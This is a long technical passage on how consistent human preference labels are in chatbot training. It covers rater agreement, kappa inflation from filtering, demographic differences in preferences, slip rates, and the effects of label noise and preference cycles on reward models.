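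In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on statistical reasoning, noticing when two possible causes are mixed together, and the logic of "if" statements. Training in psychology and medicine had large effects.

None of these studies tested whether people's choices satisfy dominance, transitivity or independence. People who are good at statistics can still violate dominance, as Birnbaum's trained experts did in 42% of their choices.

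### Professional traders

People who take financial risks for a living get far more practice than a course could give them, and they lose money when they choose badly. *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders* (Haigh and List, 2005) compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students, using a version of the Allais paradox to test independence.

*The quantum foundations of utility and value* describes the lotteries they used. In the first choice, A pays $7 for certain, while B has a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. In the second, A has a 25% chance of $7 and B has a 20% chance of $10, and both otherwise pay nothing. Splitting the branches shows how the two choices are related:

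| Chance | First choice, A | First choice, B | Second choice, A | Second choice, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $7 | $7 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $7 | $10 | $7 | $10 |
| 5% | $7 | $0 | $7 | $0 |

Within each choice, the top line is the same for A and B, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The other two lines are the same in both choices. By independence, a person who picks A in the first choice should also pick A in the second. People who violate independence typically take the certain $7 in the first choice and then gamble on the $10 in the second.

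Haigh and List found this behaviour in both traders and students, but less often among the traders. Experience may have taught the traders to avoid the mistake. People who already avoided it may also have been more likely to become traders or to stay in the job, and a comparison with students cannot separate these explanations.

Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that the paradox disappeared when she changed the display to split the outcomes. As with dominance, people with no special experience did well when the display showed which parts of the gambles were the same.

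The traders may also have an advantage in judging other people's information. *Information Cascades* also compared professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade with students, in an experiment where people decide in turn and can see earlier decisions. Over more than 1,500 decisions, the professionals judged the quality of public signals better than the students did. Being good at this does not imply being good at following independence.

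A trader who never violated independence could still be inconsistent in other ways. If traders resemble the participants studied by Dembo and colleagues, avoiding the Allais paradox would remove only a small part of their inconsistency. Traders' avoidance of the paradox would be even weaker evidence about how consistently an experienced programmer or chemist compares two chatbot answers, because independence rarely comes up in that task.

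## How often different raters agree

Most comparisons of chatbot responses don't have a right answer the way Birnbaum's choices between gambles do, so developers usually check whether their raters agree with each other.

### Early and current figures

In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors they had screened agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If raters chose both options equally often, these figures correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54 and 0.46.

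Agreement on summaries was no higher in SEAHORSE, a dataset of more than 100,000 human judgments. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites 73% agreement among the SEAHORSE raters. Gehrmann also had AI models judge whether the source article supported each summary. Two of them, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. Gehrmann thinks the two models relied on similar features of the text, which would make them agree whether or not they were right.

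Papers on newer preference datasets usually report weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The next table draws on three papers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) had raters compare the HelpSteer2 responses directly. The last row is for HelpSteer3-Preference, the larger NVIDIA dataset described earlier.

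| Dataset | What raters did | Kappa, all labels | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Compared two responses | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2 | Scored each response from 1 to 5 | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Compared two responses | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compared two responses | – | 0.890 |

These kappa figures can't be converted directly into percentages of agreement, because kappa also depends on how often raters chose each option. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they know about a user's preferences, includes an extreme case. Two people gave the same answer to one question 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because both had accepted nearly every item. When the same two people selected all the acceptable replies in each of 400 situations, they chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time.

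### Which pairs divide raters

In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

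In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better than the other.

The share of diverging pairs doesn't show how often raters have different preferences, because a pair can count as diverging even if three out of four raters agree, and mistakes alone could produce many such pairs. If all four raters preferred the same response but each chose the other by mistake 12% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous on 40% of pairs.

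The researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset that raters had disagreed on and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other starts acting like one. | 20% | 22% |
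| Length | A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | One response compares two styles of hot pot in a numbered list, and the other does so under headings. | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Both responses give a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat assume different amounts of physics. | 10% | 10% |
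| Safety | A user asks about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A user writes a sum partly in words and symbols. One response says it can't be evaluated, and the other tries. | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, and the other helps. | 5% | 4% |
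| Two kinds of refusal | A user asks why Latinos are privileged. Neither response accepts the premise, but only one says it is wrong. | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response suggests a method for finding prime numbers. | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error.

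That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and their categories include errors in the responses but not mistakes by the raters. One of the two answers about necklaces is nearly seven times as long as the other. The raters may have disagreed about length, or one of them may have clicked on the wrong answer, and the pair would look the same in either case. It would help to know how often responses also differ in length or format when raters agree about which is better. The three researchers also disagreed among themselves about the causes, with a kappa for naming exactly the same set of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

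Even so, the examples show that careful raters could reasonably disagree about many pairs. Which explanation of Schrödinger's cat is better depends on how much physics the user knows, and the prompt gives raters little information about that.

### How reward models and AI judges score contested pairs

If raters are split over two responses, a reward model could reflect this by giving the responses similar scores. To check whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained several on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs from each that they had left out of training.

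One of the models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. When raters agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was 1.22 points when raters disagreed on the winner, 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. The gap was therefore slightly smaller for contested pairs than for agreed ones, but the model still usually scored one response clearly higher.

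The researchers also tested whether contested pairs could be identified by their small gaps. They calculated how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an uncontested one, which would happen half the time by chance. For models using the standard Bradley-Terry formula, it happened 44% to 49% of the time. Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, at 49% and 40%. The uncontested pairs presumably included some that raters agreed were ties, which also have small gaps and so made the test harder.

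Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help. Models that predict a range of scores for each response did best. They identified contested pairs 58% to 65% of the time and were about as good as the standard models at predicting which response raters preferred.

AI judges also often picked a winner when human raters disagreed. With the instructions used for the Arena Hard benchmark, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the diverging MultiPref pairs, 73% of those with an agreed winner and only 43% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%.

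When raters were split over whether a chatbot should have refused, the judge also tended to favour compliance, choosing the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 50 prompts in another benchmark, WildBench, that their model predicted would be most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would object will therefore get lower scores.

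### How filtering raises kappa

The NVIDIA team calculated the highest kappas in the first table after the kind of filtering described earlier. Wang and colleagues give the figure for HelpSteer2-Preference at each stage:

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| The three closest labels for each pair, without the 10% of pairs where those three are more than two points apart | 0.843 |
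| The same, without the 22% of remaining pairs whose labels average out to zero | 0.878 |

This can happen without any rater becoming more consistent. Suppose four raters each compare five pairs of responses, A and B, and always rate one response "better", never "slightly better" or "much better".

| Pair | Four labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A, A | A, A, A |
| 2 | B, B, B, B | B, B, B |
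| 3 | A, A, A, B | A, A, A |
| 4 | B, B, B, A | B, B, B |
| 5 | A, A, B, B | Discarded |

Four raters label each pair, which gives six comparisons between raters per pair and 30 across the five pairs. The raters agree in 20 of the 30. They chose A and B equally often, so they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa is 0.33. Filtering removes 8 of the 20 labels. The remaining labels on each pair all match, so kappa rises to 1 even though no rater changed an answer.

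The filter could produce a perfect kappa even if the raters were guessing. If the four raters chose by coin toss, they would split two against two on 37.5% of pairs, which the filter would discard. On the remaining pairs, at least three raters would agree, and the filter would keep three matching labels.

The NVIDIA raters agreed more than they would have by guessing, with a kappa of 0.489 before any filtering. They used all six grades, and some pairs had only three labels, so those pairs had no outlier to remove.

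Filtering may still be a sensible way to prepare training data. If the label that differs from the other three is usually a mistake, the average of those three is a better guide to what raters prefer. But researchers can't use the same labels both to decide which ones to keep and to measure how reliable the result is. They could have new raters judge the remaining pairs and check how often the new judgments match the published labels.

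For HelpSteer3-Preference, kappas after filtering range from 0.857 for languages other than English to 0.897 for code. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. We can't tell from the filtered figures how much each of these contributed, so they are poor evidence that the raters' degrees or work experience improved agreement.

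Filtering explains only part of the difference between HelpSteer2's 0.389 and HelpSteer2-Preference's 0.878. Zhang and colleagues calculated the lower figure from the differences between the two responses' scores. A rater who gives both responses a 3 appears to have no preference, though she might choose one if asked to compare them. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the direct comparisons still favoured one response. An error in either score also changes the difference between them. The rise from 0.489 to 0.878 is a better measure of filtering's effect, because both figures come from direct comparisons.

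### Country, age, gender and politics

If raters disagree because of who they are, the choice of raters affects what a chatbot learns. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and rated the responses.

The researchers ranked the models by how often each one's responses beat those of the others. Compared with the overall ranking, Meta's Llama-7b was seven places lower among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa, and Google's Palm-2 was four places lower among those from the United States.

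Some of these shifts, which are among the largest that Kirk and colleagues found, could be noise. When they repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models changed a lot. The American and British samples each had places for at least 300 participants, so the groups from other regions were fairly small.

Preferences also varied a lot within countries. When the most popular model among US participants appeared with three others, it had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

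Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. A representative US sample tended to be less satisfied when 100 American men chose the model than when 100 representative people did. When 100 white people chose it, the US sample as a whole tended to be more satisfied, but its non-white members were less satisfied.

A much larger study found bigger differences by age than by politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two models. The table shows the average difference between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

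| Groups | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% among the youngest).

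The difference in rank doesn't show how often the age groups disagreed. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small difference in preference could move a model several places. The age groups may also have asked about different subjects, and a model could be better at some subjects than others. Kirk and colleagues found that older people in PRISM asked more often about elections and travel. Petrova and colleagues did not analyse gender or education. They work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

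Some evidence on gender differences comes from what people say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that men were less likely than women to ask for a helpful, friendly or loving AI (coefficient −0.125, standard error 0.024), and slightly less likely to ask for politeness (−0.056) and creativity (−0.041). If these coefficients are changes in probability, as their size suggests, the largest is a difference of about 12 percentage points. These differences may not appear when people judge actual responses, because in PRISM, what people said they valued in advance was only weakly related to the reasons they gave for preferring a particular response.

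Studies of safety ratings avoid the problem of different topics because everyone judges the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They labelled 60% of the conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

Which racial or ethnic group agreed most depended on how the researchers measured agreement. Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did by a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 people. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by raters from India and the United States, and found that the effects of race, gender and age depended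 on one another and on how harmful the conversation was. An average difference between men and women could therefore hide larger differences within particular groups.

### Slips, readings of "helpful" and values

Two raters can give different labels because one of them made a mistake, because they understood "helpful" differently, or because they have different values. Collecting more labels helps with mistakes, and clearer instructions help raters interpret "helpful" the same way. If their values differ, the developer has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that combining labels can remove reasonable views along with noise.

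The best way to measure raters' slips is to have them repeat comparisons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of personalised chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better.

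If these people's preferences hadn't changed, they would have had to mistakenly choose the response they liked less 20% of the time to produce that result. Two raters with identical preferences who made mistakes at that rate would agree only 68% of the time, less than Ouyang and colleagues' raters did, so mistakes could account for all of the disagreement in that earlier study. But the result comes from only ten people, and some of them may have decided the second time that the responses were equally good.

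With better data, researchers could estimate how often raters really differ. Let w be the chance that a rater gives the same label twice, b the chance that two raters agree, and q the share of pairs on which they really prefer the same response. If all raters slip equally often and independently, two people with the same preference will agree with probability w. Two people with opposite preferences will agree only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − w. So:

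b = qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

The next table applies this to raters who agree with each other 73% of the time.

| Repeat consistency (w) | Pairs on which two raters really prefer the same response (q) |
|---|---|
| 76% | 94% |
| 82% | 86% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 73% |

The first two rows use the rates at which people repeated their choices between gambles, but those rates might not apply to chatbot answers. Depending on how consistent the raters are, 73% agreement could mean that their preferences are almost identical or that their preferences differ on more than a quarter of pairs. To find out, developers would need to measure how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with each other on the same pairs.

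Asking raters to repeat their judgments can't show whether they disagree because they read "helpful" differently or because they have different values, since either can make a rater give the same label every time. How raters read the word could affect which model they choose. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants also compared the models on specific qualities, and Grok 3 came second for performing the task but eighth for communication style. Two people could agree completely on how the models compare on each quality and still pick different winners because they thought different qualities mattered more.

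Researchers could test this by giving half the raters more precise instructions. NVIDIA's raters had an order of priorities to follow, while Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on what makes a good response. If precise instructions raised agreement, that would show that raters had been using different criteria, but not that they had the same values, since people can follow a rule they disagree with. Adding details about the user to the prompt would be a similar test for cases like Schrödinger's cat.

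PRISM provides some direct evidence that raters' values differ. Participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. They rated the importance of a chatbot sharing their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Even when several participants asked the models the same question, such as "Does God exist?", their preferences differed. Differences in topic can't explain that result, but slips in rating could explain part of it.

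Ordinary preference datasets may understate differences in values because raters can only choose between the responses they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular comfort after a loss. In every country, some people leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones.

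The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values. Religious and secular raters might agree about most pairs in a typical dataset because those pairs don't include a religious answer.

The survey may exaggerate how much people differ, though, because each person's score is based on few answers. Each person answered 20 of the 60 prompts, and probably only about seven of those 20 concerned the choice between traditional and secular values. The researchers averaged each person's choices to get a score from 0 to 1. Someone who chose at random among the three responses to each prompt would typically score about 0.15 away from 0.5 by luck.

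If the differences reflect stable values, a person who chooses traditional answers on one half of the prompts should also choose them on the other half. The preference dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released alongside the survey would suit a similar test, because it has many conversations from each rater and at least ten raters for more than 2,500 sets of responses.

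## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from all its raters' judgments, including their mistakes and changes of mind, to give each response a single score. The damage depends on the kind of inconsistency. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) cancel out, and a bias that most raters share becomes part of the scores.

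### Random slips

If a share P of raters prefers response A to response B, and each rater mistakenly picks the response they don't prefer with probability e, then A gets a share e + (1 − 2e)P of the labels. For example, if P is 90% and e is 13.7%, the error rate estimated earlier for choices between lotteries, A gets 79% of the labels.

The Bradley-Terry formula can also convert a percentage, P, back to a score gap, which is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). The table shows how a 13.7% slip rate affects three pairs.

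| Raters who really prefer A | Correct gap | Labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 79% | 1.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 86% | 1.78 |

As long as people mislabel less than half the time, the reward model still scores the better response higher, but the gaps between scores shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. Even if everyone preferred response A to response B, 13.7% of labels would favour B, so the gap could not exceed 1.84. Training the language model balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model, so smaller gaps change its behaviour less.

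Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the 79% more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 90%. More labels do help establish which response more raters prefer. For a close pair, that takes about 1.9 times as many labels as it would if raters never slipped.

A developer who knows the slip rate, e, can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The corrected penalty is (1 − e) times the ordinary penalty for the recorded label, minus e times the penalty for the opposite label, all divided by 1 − 2e. Averaged over slips, this equals the penalty that the correct label would have produced. The developer has to measure the slip rate first, and the correction assumes that the rate is the same for every pair.

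### Reversing labels on purpose

To measure how much labeling mistakes harm a reward model, researchers reverse some of the labels in a dataset and train a model on it. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

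Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely resistant to noise, but the percentages make the models look more accurate than they were. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, tossing a coin, which is right half the time, would keep 71% of it. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and that model may have been only slightly better than chance. The other results for HH-RLHF were 89% to 93%.

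When the researchers reversed more labels, the reward models' probabilities also moved towards 50%, as the slip formula predicts. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the gaps directly by training two reward models on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Under the slip formula, the gap should halve at 25% for a close pair and at 19% for a pair on which 90% of raters agree, so the smaller model's result is below both predictions and the larger model's is above both.

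To test whether smaller gaps matter in use, Wu used a language model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on partly reversed labels each selected the response they scored highest for each prompt, and a reward model trained on unreversed labels scored the selections. Those scores fell as more labels were reversed. With 50% reversed, the selections were no better than random ones, as expected, because the labels then carry no information.

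Reversed labels may also do more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs removed nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while reversing the clear ones left most of it intact. This is surprising because labels on nearly tied pairs are close to random, so reversing them should do little harm. The experiment would be worth repeating because raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs.

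A milder test replaces labels with random ones, some of which match the originals by chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench with 25% of its training labels replaced, 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532 with all replaced, where random guessing would score 0.5.

Asking raters to explain their choices, as NVIDIA did, may miss many slips. An experiment by Wu suggests that a rater who clicks on the wrong response will often justify it without noticing. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain it. People failed to point out the swap in 91% of cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. The swap was harder to spot because the two responses weren't shown side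 by side, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. People who missed a swap may still have had a real preference when they chose.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the labels. A score gap of 0.85 would fit any one of these results. But A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A must add up to zero, because the sum adds each score once and subtracts it once. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The reward model ends up with the same scores as if the raters had chosen at random, and more labels won't change that.

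Such a cycle can appear even if every rater's preferences are transitive. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that researchers in social choice theory have long known about this problem. The paper studies language models' own choices, where repeated answers can mix several rankings in the same way.

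A single rater could produce a cycle by changing her criterion between comparisons. She might prefer A to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness, and C to A for honesty. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which proposes a preference model that can represent cycles, includes test data built this way from responses with separate ratings for such qualities. Because the researchers constructed these cycles deliberately, the data don't show how often raters switch criteria.

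### From gambles to texts

Birnbaum could call a choice between gambles wrong because both gambles stated their prizes and probabilities. Chatbot answers have neither, so no calculation can show that one dominates the other. The violation rates of 60% to 70% therefore don't transfer to preference labels. A rough substitute would be to have raters compare an answer with a copy that has an added error, since almost everyone should prefer the original. But that would test whether raters notice errors, while Birnbaum's pairs tested how people weigh prizes and probabilities they can see.

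Transitivity is easier to test on text because it only requires comparisons among three items. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) paid crowdworkers to judge which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 pages each, collected at least three judgments per pair and combined them by weighted majority vote. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had people compare short arguments on topics such as vaccination and gambling.

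| What people compared | Judgments per pair | Groups of three that were transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, no ties allowed | At least 3 | 96% |
| Web pages, ties allowed | At least 3 | 75% |
| Arguments, no ties allowed | About 16 | 96.2% |

When raters can't declare ties, random labels for three items would form a cycle 25% of the time and be transitive the other 75%. The 96% figures mean that about 4% of groups formed cycles.

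The 75% for judgments with ties is also above the roughly 45% expected by chance, given how often these raters chose each option. Most of the failures involved at least two ties. A rater may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. A scale with ties may therefore produce more intransitive labels even if no rater is careless.

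Slips alone could explain the 4%. If the true ranking has no cycles but each pair's majority label is wrong with probability m, a group of three forms a cycle with probability m(1 − m), so an m of about 4% would be enough. This fits Birnbaum's estimate that only about 3% of preferences in his experiment on gambles were truly intransitive, though the similar numbers are probably a coincidence.

Both studies combined labels from several people, so they can't show how consistent each person was. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier experiment in which six trained judges each compared every pair. About 99% of their judgments on groups of three items were transitive, which suggests that individuals can be very consistent on this kind of task.

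Consistency was probably easier in these tasks than in comparing chatbot answers. The crowdworkers had only relevance to consider. Toledo and colleagues chose pairs of similar length that were likely to have a clear winner. A rater comparing chatbot answers has to balance correctness, clarity, tone and length, and could weigh them differently from one pair to the next.

No comparable test on chatbot answers seems to exist. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Some popular datasets can't provide one because, as Shen and colleagues note, their raters ranked several responses at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Developers could run the test cheaply by having the same rater compare three responses two at a time. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020)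 recommends transitivity as a check on individual annotators because it doesn't require showing them anything twice.

### What agreement says about accuracy

Some comparisons do have a right answer, for example when only one response correctly names the winner of Euro 2024. If each rater is right with probability a on every such pair and raters make mistakes independently, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². As in the earlier example, 73% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. A majority of three raters would then be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%.

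The result of the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. In every case in the next table, two raters agree 73% of the time. In the middle column, raters know the answer to 46% of pairs and guess on the rest. In the last column, 20% of pairs are misleading, for example because the wrong answer is longer and more confident. Each rater is right 84% of the time on ordinary pairs but only 16% of the time on misleading ones.

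| | Equally hard pairs | Know 46%, guess the rest | 20% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| One rater is right | 84% | 73% | 70% |
| A majority of three is right | 93% | 73% | 76% |
| A majority of very many is right | Nearly 100% | 73% | 80% |

Labels with the same level of agreement can be 84% or 70% accurate, and adding raters may help a great deal or not at all. Repeated labels would help developers identify guessing, but not pairs that mislead raters. To measure how often raters are misled, developers need pairs whose correct answer they already know.

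When most people make the same mistake, a majority vote makes it more common. About 66% of the untrained group chose the dominated lottery. If groups of three of them had decided by majority vote, the dominated lottery would have won 73% of the time.

A reward model trained on misleading pairs learns whatever feature misled the raters. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's data after reversing some labels, either at random or with a probability that depended on the length of the responses. The table shows the model's accuracy.

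| Labels reversed | At random | Depending on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels according to length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. The figures rise and fall irregularly, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is usually larger than that. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, did better than DPO when labels were reversed at random, but its accuracy fell to 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when 40% of all labels were reversed according to length.

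Some methods try to model such patterns. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features such as length to estimate the chance that each label is wrong, and reports better results than methods that assume the same error rate for every pair. The researchers created the errors in their experiment, so they knew the errors followed a pattern. Real raters' biases may be harder to find, especially if nobody has measured the relevant feature.

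### Estimating how reliable each rater is

If some raters slip more than others, a developer could give their labels less weight. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, compare two common ways of describing an unreliable rater. One gives her a fixed probability of reporting the wrong label, as in the true-and-error model. The other multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each rater, often called her rationality:

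P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and with β = 0 the rater is guessing. A rater with β = 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 8. A rater with a fixed slip rate of 13.7% makes mistakes even on the most obvious pairs. So β is a better model for raters who struggle with close comparisons, and the slip rate is a better model for raters who misclick or stop paying attention.

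Neither description allows a rater to be good at one subject and bad at another. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the rater and the question. They simulated four teachers, each reliable in one region of a task, and used their comparisons to train programs to balance a pole and control a walking figure. The table shows the average final reward and its standard deviation over five runs.

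| Who answered each question | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most reliable teacher for that question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking was large, but the results for balancing varied too much for five runs to measure the difference well. The researchers also told the program which teacher was most reliable, which a developer wouldn't know. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge this and leave estimating expertise from the labels to later work. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) addresses that problem by learning the scores together with a rationality that changes with the context.

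Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, tested a simpler method on real raters. Their method gives each rater a single reliability, the probability that her label is correct, and alternates between two steps:

1. For each label, combine the rater's current reliability with the probability that the model being trained gives to her choice. The result is the probability that the label is correct.
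2. Retrain the model, counting each label partly as recorded and partly as reversed according to that probability. Then set each rater's reliability to the average for her labels.

Suppose a rater chooses a response that the model gives a 20% chance of being better. If her reliability is 90%, the probability that her label is correct is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 69%. If her reliability is 60%, the probability is 27%, and the method puts most of the label's weight on the other response.

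Cao and colleagues applied the method to MultiPref, which has labels from 227 people. For datasets that don't record who gave each label, they used a single reliability value for all raters. They evaluated the trained models with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

| Training data | Model | Win rate with DPO | Win rate with RE-PO added |
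|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, a reliability for each rater | Mistral-7B | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| MultiPref, a reliability for each rater | Llama-3-8B | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| Other data, one reliability for everyone | Mistral-7B | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Other data, one reliability for everyone | Llama-3-8B | 42.9% | 46.2% |

The average gain was just under 4 points whether or not the method could tell raters apart. Much of the benefit may therefore come from treating individual labels as uncertain rather than from identifying unreliable raters. Cao and colleagues could check this by running the method on MultiPref with the same reliability value for all 227 raters. The win rates are based on an AI judge's choices, although the researchers found similar gains with a second judge.

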